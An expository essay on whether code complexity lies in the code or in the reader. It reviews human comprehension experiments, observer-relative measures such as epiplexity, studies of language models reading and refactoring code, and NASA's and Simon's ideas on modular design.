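The correlation with time looks far stronger than any Scalabrino and colleagues found, partly because the two studies calculated their correlations differently. Muñoz Barón and colleagues averaged the results of everyone who read the same piece of code, which cancels out many of the differences between readers, while Scalabrino and colleagues used the individual evaluations. If differences between pieces of code account for a quarter of the variation in individual reading times, a correlation of 0.54 with the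 averages shrinks to 0.27 with individual times. The two studies also report different correlation coefficients, and 0.16 in the earlier study corresponds to about 0.25 in the later one.

Cognitive Complexity therefore predicts a group's average time better than it predicts a particular reader's time. This is consistent with both views of complexity. On the intrinsic view, the code has one complexity, and individual readers add noise to it. On the relational view, the average describes one more observer, the typical participant.

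The pooled data are also weak evidence about the code that teams worry about most. By default, SonarQube flags a function as too complex when its Cognitive Complexity is above 15, and only two of the ten experiments included any code with a score that high.

### Metrics in the brain scanner

Peitek and colleagues looked for signs of effort in the brain using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen and so shows which regions are working harder. Nineteen students lay in the scanner and worked out what each of 16 short Java programs would print, with up to a minute for each. For comparison, they also searched code for opening brackets.

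Cyclomatic complexity did not correlate with brain activity, time or correct answers. Lines of code, a Halstead measure and a count of how values depend on earlier values did correlate with correct answers, at between −0.41 and −0.46. They also correlated with how much activity fell in the brain's *default mode network*, which is active when the mind wanders and less active when people concentrate. An earlier study by the group had found this link for vocabulary but not for length.

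Cyclomatic complexity was a poor guide to the difficulty of two of the programs, both 17 lines long. One checked wind speeds for a hurricane and had a cyclomatic complexity of 7. Every participant solved it, in 21.5 seconds on average. The other averaged a list of numbers and had a cyclomatic complexity of only 3, but just 47% solved it, and they took 49 seconds. Peitek and colleagues explain that people could skip some of the conditions in the hurricane program once they had found the answer. They only had to find the result for one input, whereas someone checking the program for every possible wind speed would have had to follow all the branches.

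The experiment is too small to settle how much each metric matters. With 16 programs, correlations beyond ±0.36 arise by chance about one time in twenty, so the weaker correlations with time, between 0.22 and 0.26, may be due to chance. The highest cyclomatic complexity among the programs was 8, below the level at which SonarQube raises a warning. Code structure still mattered, since the number of branching statements and the depth of loop nesting each predicted brain activity better than cyclomatic complexity did. Cognitive Complexity had a small correlation at best.

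After the scan, the students sorted the programs by difficulty. Their ratings correlated at −0.77 with the share of correct answers but at no more than 0.20 with any of the four main metrics. Their self-assessments were more accurate than those in the study by Scalabrino and colleagues, perhaps because these students had already tried to solve each program.

### Longer code scores higher

A problem with most metrics is that they tend to rise with the length of the code, because a long method has room for more branches, symbols and nesting. Peitek and colleagues chose programs that would vary on different metrics, but lines of code still had a correlation of 0.57 with cyclomatic complexity. Limits such as the size of the scanner's screen made some overlap between the metrics unavoidable.

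The *maintainability index*, a widely used combination of metrics, shows how much length can dominate. Kapitsaki, Lavazza and colleagues, in *A Replicated Study on Factors Affecting Software Understandability*, give it as

MI = 171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 M − 16.2 ln L,

where V is Halstead volume, M is cyclomatic complexity and L is lines of code. A high value means that the code should be easy to maintain. The Java methods they studied had an average volume of 936, an average cyclomatic complexity of 10.7 and an average length of 33.6 lines. For a method with these values, the lines take away 57 points and the volume 36, while cyclomatic complexity takes away only 2.5. Since volume also grows with length, the index mostly measures how long the code is.

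If a metric predicts reading time, it may only be because long code takes longer to read. To check this, a researcher can calculate how well the metric predicts time among pieces of similar length. Statisticians call this a *partial correlation*:

r = (r_MT − r_ML r_LT) / √((1 − r_ML²)(1 − r_LT²)),

where r_MT is the correlation between metric and time, r_ML between metric and length, and r_LT between length and time. Take the 0.54 that Muñoz Barón and colleagues found for time, and suppose that length has a correlation of 0.8 with the metric and 0.65 with time. The partial correlation is then only 0.04, so the metric adds almost nothing. If both of those correlations are 0.5, it is 0.39, and the metric is still useful. These figures for length are invented, because the pooled analysis did not correct for the length of the code. How much of its result comes from nesting and how much from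 length is still an open question.

If length predicts reading time, that is compatible with the intrinsic view, because length is a property of the code. But a company that wants to know which code takes long to read could then count lines and ignore the more elaborate scores. A programmer who shortened a method just to improve its score could also make it harder to understand, for example by replacing the list of months with the formula.

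### Misleading patterns and names

Experiments can get around much of this problem by comparing small pieces of code that do the same thing. In 2017 Dan Gopstein and colleagues used this approach to study *atoms of confusion*, tiny patterns in code that lead people to misread what it does. One comes from the programming language C:

```c
b = a++;
```

If `a` is 5, this line sets `b` to 5 and then raises `a` to 6. Many readers expect `b` to be 6. A clearer version takes two steps:

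```c
b = a;
a = a + 1;
```

Neither version has branches or loops, so they have the same cyclomatic complexity and Cognitive Complexity. The clearer one is longer and has a Halstead volume of about 19, compared with 8 for the confusing one, not counting semicolons. So the first two measures don't reflect the difference in clarity, and Halstead volume ranks the versions in the wrong order.

In the first experiment, 73 people worked out by hand what small C programs would print. They made significantly more mistakes on programs containing one of these patterns than on equivalent programs without it. In a second experiment, the researchers used larger programs with and without the patterns. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues, 2026) reuses data from 42 participants in the second experiment, and from another experiment in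 which 97 people compared pieces of code containing such patterns.

Names have a similar effect. *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (Wyrich, Bogner and Wagner, 2022) describes an experiment in which professional developers searched for a defect in short pieces of C# code whose names were full words, abbreviations or single letters. They found the defects faster when the names were words. Replacing each name with a single letter changes neither the control flow nor the number of different symbols, so all four metrics stay the same.

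These results do not by themselves refute the intrinsic view, because patterns and names are both in the source code. A better metric could check for known atoms of confusion and look names up in a dictionary. Scalabrino and colleagues did measure whether names used dictionary words, but this predicted little in their experiment. And a name helps only readers who know the word. Renaming `month` to `kuukausi` would help a programmer who reads Finnish, but most others would not understand it.

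### The same code for different readers

The clearest evidence that the reader matters comes from a 2023 attempt by Luigi Lavazza and colleagues to repeat an earlier experiment. They asked three master's students with very similar skills to find and fix faults in 28 Java methods. Models based on code metrics predicted how long each repair would take, usually with an average error of 27–32%.

Kapitsaki and colleagues gave the same methods to seven bachelor's students in Cyprus, whose skills differed more. This time no metric correlated with the time taken. When several students fixed the same fault, the slowest often took nearly twice as long as the fastest. In eight cases, only one of the students who tried a task solved it. Kapitsaki and colleagues conclude that the effect of the code is visible only among similar readers, which is what the relational view predicts. But with three students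 in one study and seven in the other, the difference could also be due to chance.

Hao and colleagues compared readers at different levels of skill more directly. Thirty-five programmers each studied four Java programs of 26 to 49 lines while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Electrodes on the scalp measured their mental load, relative to the load of reading a fairy tale. One program ran the Game of Life, a simulation of cells on a grid. Its average load was about 30 for the four experts and 47 for the 23 least experienced participants. The experts returned to parts of the code 32 times, and the less experienced readers 112 times. A metric calculated from the code gives the program the same score whoever reads it.

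Of the four programs, the Game of Life had the highest cyclomatic complexity, Halstead scores and Cognitive Complexity, but a sorting program caused more load on average. Ranking the programs by number of lines matched their ranking by load. This may be partly because the researchers added up the load over time, so longer programs could accumulate more.

Hao and colleagues propose using the eye movements themselves as a metric. They divide a program into regions and count how often a reader returns to each one. Across regions, these counts correlated with mental load at 0.91 to 0.99, depending on how the researchers defined a return. These correlations are unusually high, partly because each additional visit to a region also adds to its total load. The method can identify where someone is struggling, but it can't identify difficult code before anyone has read it.

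Even a single reader's familiarity with code can change. Kuang, Söderberg and colleagues (2026), in *GazePrinter*, had 40 novices work on two unfamiliar web applications and asked why one seemed more complex than the other. The most common reason, given by 25, was unfamiliarity, such as having little experience with Java or with the technology behind web pages. Eleven mentioned the structure of the code, and seven its volume. Thirty-three said working on the first application had helped with the second, often because the two had similar designs. Kuang and colleagues argue that some aspects of code's complexity are fixed, such as its size, but that complexity is mostly a perception that changes with what the programmer knows. A nested method is easier to understand the second time, even though its cyclomatic complexity and Cognitive Complexity are the same.

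People's explanations of their own difficulties are weak evidence, and novices may blame unfamiliarity because they lack the experience to recognise bad design. The point about reading something twice is harder to dismiss. No score calculated only from the code can reflect the effect of a second reading, however many features it includes.

### Predicting readers with a model of cognition

Another approach is to model the reader. Lehmen and colleagues tested Centaur, a large language model that other researchers had trained on people's responses in 160 psychology experiments, none of which concerned programming comprehension. They gave Centaur the tasks from nine earlier studies of code comprehension and each participant's previous answers, then measured how much probability it assigned to the participant's next answer.

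They did the same with Llama 3.1, the model Centaur was built from. Centaur did better in seven of the nine studies. It typically gave people's actual answers a probability of about 20%, compared with 16% for Llama, a small effect size of 0.17. Centaur had no clear advantage in one of the experiments on atoms of confusion and did slightly worse in another. Lehmen and colleagues suggest that these patterns involve mental processes that Centaur's training covered less well.

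The improvement came mainly from better use of the code and the task description, whereas Llama relied more on the participant's earlier answers. This suggests that some of what psychologists learn from simple laboratory tasks carries over to reading code. But the researchers did not compare Centaur with code metrics, so we can't tell from this experiment which would be better at finding difficult code.

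### What counts as understanding

All of these results depend on how the researchers tested understanding. Wyrich (2023), in *Source Code Comprehension*, observes that researchers have never agreed on how to define it, so each experiment measures whatever its tasks require, such as predicting an output, finding a fault, answering questions or rating the code. The few studies that have compared such measures mostly found that they do not correlate. A metric can therefore predict understanding in one experiment but not in another without either result being wrong.

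Many of the experiments also used students and code that fits on one screen. A professional who maintains a large system must find the relevant file, remember decisions from years ago and predict what a change will affect elsewhere. The effects of branching or nesting could be larger at that scale, or they could be too small to notice next to these other difficulties.

Whether a metric predicts difficulty can depend on the task, even when the readers are the same. Nadia Kasto and Jacqueline Whalley, whose work Muñoz Barón and colleagues review, compared code metrics with students' results on an exam in an introductory Java course. Cyclomatic complexity and nesting depth correlated significantly with how well students traced code step by step, but neither correlated significantly with how well they could explain in plain English what the code was for.

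## Does the observer have to be human?

The readers in the code-reading experiments were people, but the relational view doesn't require a human observer. In *Towards a Generalized Theory of Observers*, Elshatlawy, Rickles and colleagues (2025) require an observer to have at least inputs, internal states that change with the inputs, outputs that depend on the states, and a boundary between itself and its surroundings. The outputs must also affect later inputs. A thermostat qualifies because it registers whether a room is cold or hot and switches a heater that changes the next reading. An electron doesn't qualify because it has no internal mechanism that updates in response to what it measures.

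This definition allows machines to be observers but gives no way to calculate how complex something is for them. One proposal is to describe the observer by its computing resources, such as the number of steps it can carry out. Complexity would then be relative to an observer, as the relational view requires, but its definition would not mention people or their minds.

### Structure within a time limit

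In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Marc Finzi and colleagues define *epiplexity* as the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. Like sophistication, it divides a description into structure and noise. Unlike sophistication, it applies to a source that produces strings with certain probabilities rather than to a single string, and it considers only models that run within a time limit T.

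A model here is a program P that can calculate a probability P(x) for any string x. With an efficient code, writing down x then takes about log₂ 1/P(x) bits, so likely strings are short to write. Among all the models that run within the time limit, let P\* be the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and E is the average over the strings X that the source produces. The length of the best model is the epiplexity,

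S_T(X) = |P\*|,

and the average number of bits still needed for the data is the *time-bounded entropy*,

H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P\*(X)].

A source that alternates zeros with coin tosses for 1,000 places has about 60 bits of structure and 500 bits of randomness, the same division as under sophistication. A model that treats every place as a coin toss might be 20 bits long, but it leaves 1,000 bits of data, so the total is 1,020 bits instead of about 560. Almost any observer would arrive at this division, because both models run quickly.

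### Random to anyone without the seed

The time limit matters much more for a *pseudorandom generator*, a program that stretches a short random string, the *seed*, into a long string that looks random. In cryptography, the generator's outputs must be ones that no *polynomial-time* test can distinguish from coin tosses noticeably better than by guessing. A test runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input.

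Suppose the generator is 2,000 bits long and turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits. The Kolmogorov complexity of any output is then at most about 2,300 bits, because a program containing only the generator and the seed can print it.

An observer with unlimited time could run the generator on all 2²⁵⁶ seeds and see which outputs occur. The best model for that observer would be about 2,000 bits long, and the only randomness left would be the 256 bits that specify the seed. But a machine that tried a billion billion seeds a second would need about 4 × 10⁵¹ years to try them all. For an observer without that much time, the best model is "a million coin tosses", so the epiplexity is perhaps 20 bits and the time-bounded entropy is close to a million.

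Finzi and colleagues prove that this holds for every polynomial-time observer. Suppose a fast model gave the generator's outputs noticeably higher probabilities than the coin-toss model does. Someone could then label a string "generated" whenever the fast model gave it a high probability. Few strings of real coin tosses would get this label, because the probabilities of all strings add up to one and only a small share of them can be high. This test would separate the generator's outputs from coin tosses, which the definition of a pseudorandom generator rules out. The proof assumes that such generators exist, which nobody has proved, although modern cryptography depends on it.

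Putting a time limit on Kolmogorov complexity would not give this result. The generator is fast, so a program of about 2,300 bits that contains the seed can print the output almost at once. The hard part is finding the seed. Epiplexity reflects that difficulty because one model has to cover everything the source might produce. If the source could produce only one output, a fast model could contain the right seed, and the whole description would count as structure. The measure therefore suits sources of data better than single files.

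What the observer knows also matters. If two observers have identical computers but only one knows the seed of a pseudorandom generator, its output can contain a million bits of randomness for the observer without the seed and nearly zero for the other. Finzi and colleagues allow for this with a conditional version of their measure, much like conditional Kolmogorov complexity.

### Usable information

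In 2020 Xu and colleagues had already proposed measuring the information that a limited observer can use. As *From Entropy to Epiplexity* describes it, their *V-entropy* is the lowest average number of bits that any model in a chosen family V needs for the data:

H_V(X) = min E[log₂ 1/P(X)], taken over the models P in V.

Under V-entropy, processing a message can increase the information in it, which is impossible in standard information theory. If no model in V can break a cipher, an encrypted letter is noise to all of them, and decrypting it creates information they can use.

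V-entropy measures only what remains unpredictable, not how much a model had to learn, so it can't distinguish a trivial source from one that is easy to predict only after a lot of learning. The family V also limits how long a model may run, but not how long it takes to find, so V might contain an excellent model that no realistic amount of training would reach. When Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity, they count the time spent training the model as well as the time spent using it.

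### Three rules of the same length

Nobody can search through every program that runs within a time limit, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and estimate how much information they absorb. As a network learns, it needs fewer bits to encode each new token. The simplest estimate adds up the extra bits each token took compared with the number needed at the end of training. For example, a network that averages 4 bits per token over a million tokens and ends at 3 has absorbed about a million bits.

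They tested this on *elementary cellular automata*. These are rows of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a fixed rule sets a cell's next value from its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of values, so eight bits specify a rule. The researchers applied a rule 48 times to random rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the last row from the first.

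Rule 15 produces regular patterns, which the models soon predicted almost perfectly, so both epiplexity and time-bounded entropy were low. The models made no progress on rule 30, so entropy was as high as possible and epiplexity was close to zero. Rule 54 mixes order and disorder, and the models kept improving slowly, which meant high epiplexity. All three rules are eight bits long and take the same work to run, so rule length could not have predicted the difference.

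More computing power can also make a source simpler. In another experiment with rule 54, models that predicted the last row directly seemed to learn shortcuts, such as recognising patterns that move along the row and predicting the results of their collisions. For these models, epiplexity rose with computing power. Above a certain level of computing power, models that worked through the rows in between did better, and epiplexity dropped abruptly, probably because these models had learned to apply the short rule repeatedly. An observer with less computing power may therefore need a longer description. Finzi and colleagues expect this to be rare for natural data, where more computing power should usually reveal more structure.

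The estimates have several limits, most of which the paper states. The simple method is not rigorous and usually gives figures several times higher than a more careful one, though the two tend to rank data in a similar order. Both methods search only among neural networks, so a different kind of program might be shorter. The paper proves that sources with high epiplexity exist, but the amount it proves grows only with the logarithm of the data's length. A high score also doesn't guarantee that the structure a model has learned will help with a particular task.

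Epiplexity shows that a measure can depend on an observer without depending on human psychology. However, it still assumes that the observer's task is to assign probabilities to data. A mechanic repairing a machine may need only a small part of the structure that epiplexity counts, or may need facts that a good predictor can ignore. People also have limits besides time, such as how many interacting variables they can relate at once. The definition can include other restrictions, but applying it to a programmer would require a precise account of which models a programmer's mind can run.

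### Predicting when a model will fail

A more direct approach is to give language models code and see where they make mistakes. People and models should often struggle with the same code if it is hard because of the work it requires of any reader, but models might not struggle if the difficulty comes from peculiarities of human memory.

Mächtle, Serr and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave models a Python program, an input and an output, and asked whether the program would produce that output from that input. The wrong outputs came from running the same program on a different input, so they had the right general form. On a test set of about 12,500 questions, the best model, GPT-OSS 120B, answered 96% correctly, and three other general-purpose models answered about 74% correctly.

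The researchers then tried to predict which questions each model would get right. They calculated about 300 features of the code without running it, including length, cyclomatic complexity and the numbers of loops and branches. Predictors using the 17 or so most informative features for each model had an average AUROC of 0.63. AUROC is the chance that a predictor scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. Using all the features lowered the average to 0.55. The best features mostly reflected length, and they differed from model to model.

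The researchers also trained a small language model to predict each larger model's success directly from the text of the program, input and output. These predictors had an average AUROC of 0.86, so the failures follow patterns, though the patterns are hard to identify. Part of this score may not reflect the code's difficulty. The general-purpose models mostly made one kind of mistake, either accepting wrong outputs or rejecting right ones, so a predictor that could often distinguish right outputs from wrong ones could predict many of their failures.

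Mächtle and colleagues conclude that models' understanding of code diverges from human reasoning, but their experiment cannot show this because no people took part. It shows that traditional metrics are poor predictors of models' success, but these metrics are also poor predictors of people's understanding. In the experiment by Scalabrino and colleagues, the strongest single metric put two evaluations in the right order about 58% of the time. The equivalent figure for models is 63%, even with a combination of features chosen to fit each model.

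Nor do two weak correlations with a metric reveal how people and models compare with each other. If a metric has correlation a with human difficulty and b with model difficulty, the correlation between the two kinds of difficulty can be anywhere in the range

ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

When a and b are both 0.2, the range runs from −0.92 to 1. People and models could find exactly the same code hard, or nearly opposite code, and the metric would predict difficulty equally poorly in both cases.

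### When metrics do predict errors

Metrics did much better in a smaller experiment. Esfahani, Kahani and Ajila (2026) collected 300 short Python functions for *Complexity-Aware Evaluation of LLM Comprehension* and sorted them into three bands by cyclomatic complexity and nesting depth. The highest band contained functions with a cyclomatic complexity of at least 7 or at least four levels of nesting. Two older models had to predict what each function would return for a given input.

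| Model | Low complexity | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 93.5% correct | 80.0% | 52.8% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 87.0% correct | 69.2% | 47.2% |

The correlation between cyclomatic complexity and correct answers was about −0.4 for both models. For DeepSeek-Coder-V2, this corresponds to an AUROC of nearly 0.8, far above the 0.63 in the larger experiment.

Much of the gap could come from how Esfahani and colleagues chose the functions. All 72 in the highest band came from two collections of difficult problems, LeetCode and BigCodeBench-Hard, while most of the others came from easier collections. Those 72 may have been hard for reasons besides their branches and nesting. The highest band included 80% of the LeetCode functions and 71% of the BigCodeBench-Hard functions, yet DeepSeek-Coder-V2 did better on LeetCode, with 65% correct against 47%. Something other than the complexity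 band must have contributed to that difference.

Length may also have played a part. *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) tested 52 metrics on 118 applications built around language models and found that 42 of them added nothing to what code size already predicted. It studied the applications' complexity, not how well models could read them, but in a study of comprehension, too, a metric's apparent effect could come from code size. *Can Large Language Models Model Programs Formally?* (2026) found a similar decline when models translated Python programs into TLA+, a language for describing precisely how a system behaves. Models did worse when programs had higher cyclomatic complexity, deeper loops or more variables.

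Esfahani and colleagues also asked the models short-answer questions about 60 of the functions, such as what the function was for or what a variable did. DeepSeek-Coder-V2's score fell by 25 percentage points from the lowest band to the highest, compared with 41 points when it had to predict exact outputs. With only 20 functions in each band, the comparison is rough, but it resembles the difference Kasto and Whalley found between how students trace code and how they explain it. A reader has to get every step right to trace code, but can rely on recognising a familiar kind of program to explain it.

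The prompts also told the models to give only the final value, which is similar to asking a person to follow nested loops without pencil and paper. As with rule 54, a model that can write out intermediate steps is effectively a different observer, and the same function may be much easier for it.

### Surprise and brain signals

Two studies compared people and models on the same code. *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2025) used *perplexity*, which measures how improbable a token is according to a language model. A token that the model gave a probability of 1 in 50 has a perplexity of 50.

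The human data came from recordings that Annabelle Bergum and colleagues had made of 24 programmers. Each programmer worked out the results of 72 short Java snippets while an eye tracker recorded where they looked and scalp electrodes recorded how their brains responded. Some snippets contained atoms of confusion, and the rest used clearer equivalents. The researchers looked for a signal over the front of the head that is strongest about 600 milliseconds after someone reads something unexpected but plausible. In ordinary language, people produce it when "he bought her a pearl necklace for her" ends with "birthday" instead of the expected "collection".

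The model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, had higher perplexity on atoms of confusion than on the clearer code. In one pair, the highest perplexity in the relevant part of the code was 1 in the clear version and 555 in the confusing one. Among the confusing pieces, perplexity matched the programmers' responses fairly well, with higher perplexity going with a stronger brain signal (a correlation of 0.47). It did not match their responses to the small differences among the clear pieces, where the correlation was 0.05 and could easily be chance.

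Abdelsalam and colleagues also used perplexity to find confusing code without a list of known patterns. By searching for sharp peaks, they found 64% of the atoms, along with many other places in the code. Perplexity at these peaks correlated with the brain signal at 0.37 in the confusing code and 0.31 in the clear code.

Surprise is different from misunderstanding. A programmer may be startled by an odd line and still work out the right answer, and a model can give a token a low probability but predict the program's output correctly. The data were also limited, with at most 12 usable recordings per atom and only programmers of intermediate experience. However, five other models gave very similar results, so the match was not specific to one model.

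### Understanding the same methods

In *On Behavioral Alignment of Model-Code and Human-Code Understandability via Behavioral Proxies*, Rong, Yadavally and colleagues (2026) start from the relational view and count models as readers. They used the Java methods and the 63 participants from the experiment by Scalabrino and colleagues, and gave nine language models the same questions in multiple-choice form. They counted a method as understood if the person or model answered at least half the questions correctly. Each model answered every question 50 times, and they scored its most common answer.

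The researchers also tried approaches that don't need prepared questions. They had each model summarise a method 50 times and treated consistent summaries as a sign of understanding. A model can be consistently wrong, so they tried two further versions in which stronger models either supplied a reference summary or judged whether the summaries were correct.

The main score was F1, which combines *precision*, the share of "understandable" verdicts that people's results confirmed, with *recall*, the share of understandable cases that the verdicts found:

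F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

GPT-4o had an F1 of 72.2% when it answered the questions itself, and GPT-3.5 had 72.7%. Rong and colleagues call this partial alignment. But people understood the code in 57% of cases, so a program that always answered "understandable" would have an F1 of 72.6%, with a precision of 57% and a recall of 100%. Most AUROCs were close to 0.5, which also suggests that the models could barely separate what people understood from what they didn't.

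The same problem affects the study's most striking result, that models agree best with professional developers. The published scores imply how often each group understood the code, and so how well the constant answer would do:

| Readers | Cases they understood | F1 for always answering "understandable" | F1 for GPT-4o answering the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates | 42% | 59.2% | 60.0% |
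| Master's students | 49% | 65.4% | 65.4% |
| PhD students | 62% | 76.9% | 72.0% |
| Professionals | 76% | 86.4% | 87.4% |

GPT-4o's score rises from undergraduates to professionals almost exactly as the score for the constant answer does, so most of its apparent agreement with professionals comes from professionals understanding more of the code. The AUROC figures provide some better evidence. For professionals, one model reached 0.71 when the researchers compared its summaries with a reference, while the figures for undergraduates and master's students stayed close to 0.5. But these are the highest values from a range of possible cut-offs, so they look better than they would on new data.

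Telling a model to answer as a bachelor's student or a senior engineer did not reliably bring it closer to that group. Rong and colleagues think more training or examples might help. For now, a team can't rely on a model's imitation of a beginner to judge whether beginners can follow its code.

### Code that models can change safely

Some developers now call code "AI-friendly" if AI tools can work on it reliably. In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026) tested whether code that is easier for people is also safer for models to change. They used CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that falls when a file has problems such as deep nesting or overlong conditions. A file counts as healthy if it scores at least 9. Earlier studies by some of the same researchers found that CodeHealth scores match people's judgments of maintainability.

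The researchers asked models to *refactor* 5,000 Python programs, that is, to improve their design without changing what they do. The programs were all 60 to 120 lines long, which limited the effect of length. If a program failed its tests afterwards, the model had broken it.

| Model | Healthy programs it broke | Unhealthy programs it broke |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 19% | 28% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44% | 59% |
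| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 16% |

All five medium-sized models broke significantly fewer healthy programs. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which refactored only 1,000 programs, the difference could be due to chance. The coding agent Claude Code, running the same model, broke about 5% of both kinds and usually made more cautious changes.

Unhealthy code may be harder for models to understand, but it also gives them more to change and so more chances to make mistakes. Among the refactorings that still passed their tests, the models improved the CodeHealth score more often when the original program was unhealthy. CodeHealth was also a weak predictor for individual programs, with an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.57 when combined with perplexity and length. Two of the researchers work at CodeScene, which sells a product that uses the metric.

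Borg and colleagues found no meaningful link between CodeHealth and perplexity. This need not contradict the results on brain signals, because they averaged perplexity over whole files. A single confusing token hardly affects the average for a hundred lines, and deeply nested code can consist of ordinary tokens.

### What a shared difficulty would show

If better experiments establish that people and models struggle with the same code, this would count against the idea that the difficulty comes only from the limits of human working memory. It would not show that the difficulty is in the code alone, because people and models are not independent readers. Both learn from code that people wrote. If most programmers avoid a pattern, both will rarely see it and may find it surprising for that reason.

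Abdelsalam and colleagues cite an experiment by Casey Casalnuovo and colleagues in which programmers read pieces of code that did the same thing but differed in perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the code. The programmers were slower and less accurate on the versions with higher perplexity. Perplexity can therefore predict difficulty for people even when the code's behaviour is the same, but the less predictable version might be harder only because it is less familiar.

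Researchers could separate these explanations by training one model on ordinary code and another on code in which a confusing pattern, such as `b = a++`, is standard. If only the first model made mistakes on the pattern, the difficulty would come mainly from unfamiliarity. If both did, the cause would more likely be the work needed to follow it.

Some difficulties don't depend on experience. If the assumptions behind cryptography are right, no amount of reading will let a person or a model predict the output of a good pseudorandom generator in a realistic time without its seed. Tracing a long program may be partly like this, since a reader who can't find a shortcut has to carry out the steps. But a reader can learn an unfamiliar name or an odd use of `++` once and recognise it from then on.

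Any overlap between people and models may also change as models improve. Abdelsalam and colleagues point to studies of ordinary language in which models beyond a certain size matched human reading less closely. Most of the models in these experiments on code date from 2025 or earlier. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes on short programs, so researchers will need larger and harder programs to test whether it still has trouble with the same code people do.

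## How should software be designed if human understanding is the limit?

In 2007 the office of NASA's chief engineer asked engineers at five space centres and laboratories to study onboard spacecraft software, which had caused problems on various missions. They spent little time on formal metrics and took complexity to mean "how hard something is to understand or verify" (Dvorak, 2009, *NASA Study on Flight Software Complexity*).

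This makes complexity relative to an observer, and the team concluded that training can reduce it. An engineer who knows control theory sees a clear structure in a well-designed program for steering a spacecraft, while one who doesn't struggles with the same code. The untrained engineer is also much less likely to write a well-structured program, so training can eventually improve the code itself. Tools matter too, because of the words "or verify". Software that scans source code can take minutes to find some mistakes that might take weeks to discover by testing, even if nobody understands the program any better.

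### Difficulty that moved to the operators

In some parts of NASA, flight software has grown about tenfold every ten years. The Voyager probes of 1977 had about 3,000 lines of code, and the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter of 2005 had 545,000. Three of the centres showed no such trend. At Goddard Space Flight Center, missions from 1997 to 2009 had between 28,000 and 150,000 lines, with no steady rise. The staff expected this because many of the missions were alike. Dvorak's team attributed most of the growth to more ambitious missions, and warned that lines of code are a poor measure of complexity. Dvorak notes that engineers have learned to build systems a thousand times larger than those of 1968, and that much of what once seemed complex has become routine.

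Leaving out a function or a repair limits the size of flight software. When managers were short of time, they asked whether operators on the ground could work around the gap, and they often discussed it no further if the answer was yes. Each workaround is a small burden, but a mission can accumulate hundreds, and the operators have to remember them all. Developers write a function once, but operators must keep using the workaround and can make a mistake each time. On the Cassini mission to Saturn, managers dropped a feature for sequencing commands, then reversed the decision after an operations engineer showed that some scientific work would be impossible without it.

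If complexity is measured from the flight code alone, leaving something out of the code can look like an improvement even when it makes more work for operators. Under the relational view, this shift is visible because developers and operators get separate scores. A defender of the intrinsic view could also detect it by counting the operators' procedures as part of the system. But someone still has to decide how much extra work for operators is acceptable to spare the developers, and Dvorak recommends including operators in that decision.

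### What a reader can ignore

NASA's team considered good architecture the most important defence against avoidable complexity. A system's architecture is how its designers divide it into parts and connect them. A good division lets people understand one part while ignoring most of the others.

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon called a system *nearly decomposable* if its parts interact strongly within groups but only weakly between groups. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. The walls between rooms insulate well, but the partitions that divide each room into cubicles let heat through easily. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, those in the same room reach a common temperature within hours, almost regardless of the other rooms. The rooms take days to reach the same temperature as each other, and during that time only each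 room's average temperature matters.

Suppose ten rooms have twenty cubicles each. The 200 cubicles form 19,900 pairs, but someone predicting temperatures over the next few days can use one thermometer per room and consider only the 45 pairs of rooms. Someone predicting how warm a particular desk will be in ten minutes needs to know about the cubicles in the desk's room but can ignore the other nine rooms.

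What a person can ignore therefore depends on the question and how exact the answer must be, but also on the building. If the walls between the rooms were as thin as the partitions, neither simplification would work.

Simon left open how much of the world really has this structure and how much we overlook the parts that don't. Software designers can create this structure, but the machine their program controls may limit them. On some spacecraft, the antenna can't point at Earth while the camera points at its target, and running the heaters while the thrusters fire would overload the power supply. The code for each of these devices therefore has to take account of another.

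Another of Simon's examples shows how much work separate parts can save. A safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each, so a burglar who tries combinations at random will need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can set them one at a time in about 500 attempts. The click is a property of the safe, but it helps only a burglar who can hear it. Programmers get a similar advantage when they can test each part of a program separately.

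The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra applied similar reasoning to the steps within a program. In the 1960s many programs used *go to* statements, which make the computer jump to another line. A reader who arrives at a line can't tell what has already happened without tracing every jump that leads there. Dijkstra wanted programmers to use a few regular forms instead, such as sequences, choices and loops, each with one way in and one way out. Because tests can reveal mistakes but can't show that there are none, he thought programmers had to be able to reason about their programs and should write programs that small minds could handle.

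Suppose a program makes ten two-way choices in a row, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths through it. A reader doesn't have to follow every path if they can state what each choice achieves whichever branch runs, such as "the price now includes tax". They can check the twenty branches and then the ten statements in order, which takes 30 steps. With fifty choices, they need 150 steps instead of following about a million billion paths. Designing software this way would help any bounded observer, including a fast computer, so the benefit doesn't depend on anything peculiar to human memory.

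In 1972 David Parnas asked where the boundaries between a program's parts, or *modules*, should go. He compared two designs for a program that makes an alphabetical index of titles, listing each title under every word in it. One design had a module for each step, such as reading the titles, rearranging the words and sorting the results. Every module worked directly on the stored text, so changing how it was stored meant changing them all. In the other design, a single module stored the text and the others got the characters they needed from it, so only that module had to change when the storage method did.

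Parnas called this principle *information hiding*. Each module should hide a design decision that is difficult, or that is likely to change, so that people working on other modules don't need to know it. Ousterhout (2018), in the lecture notes *Modular Design*, defines a module's *interface* as everything about it that other modules must know. Someone reading the rest of the program can ignore everything else about the module.

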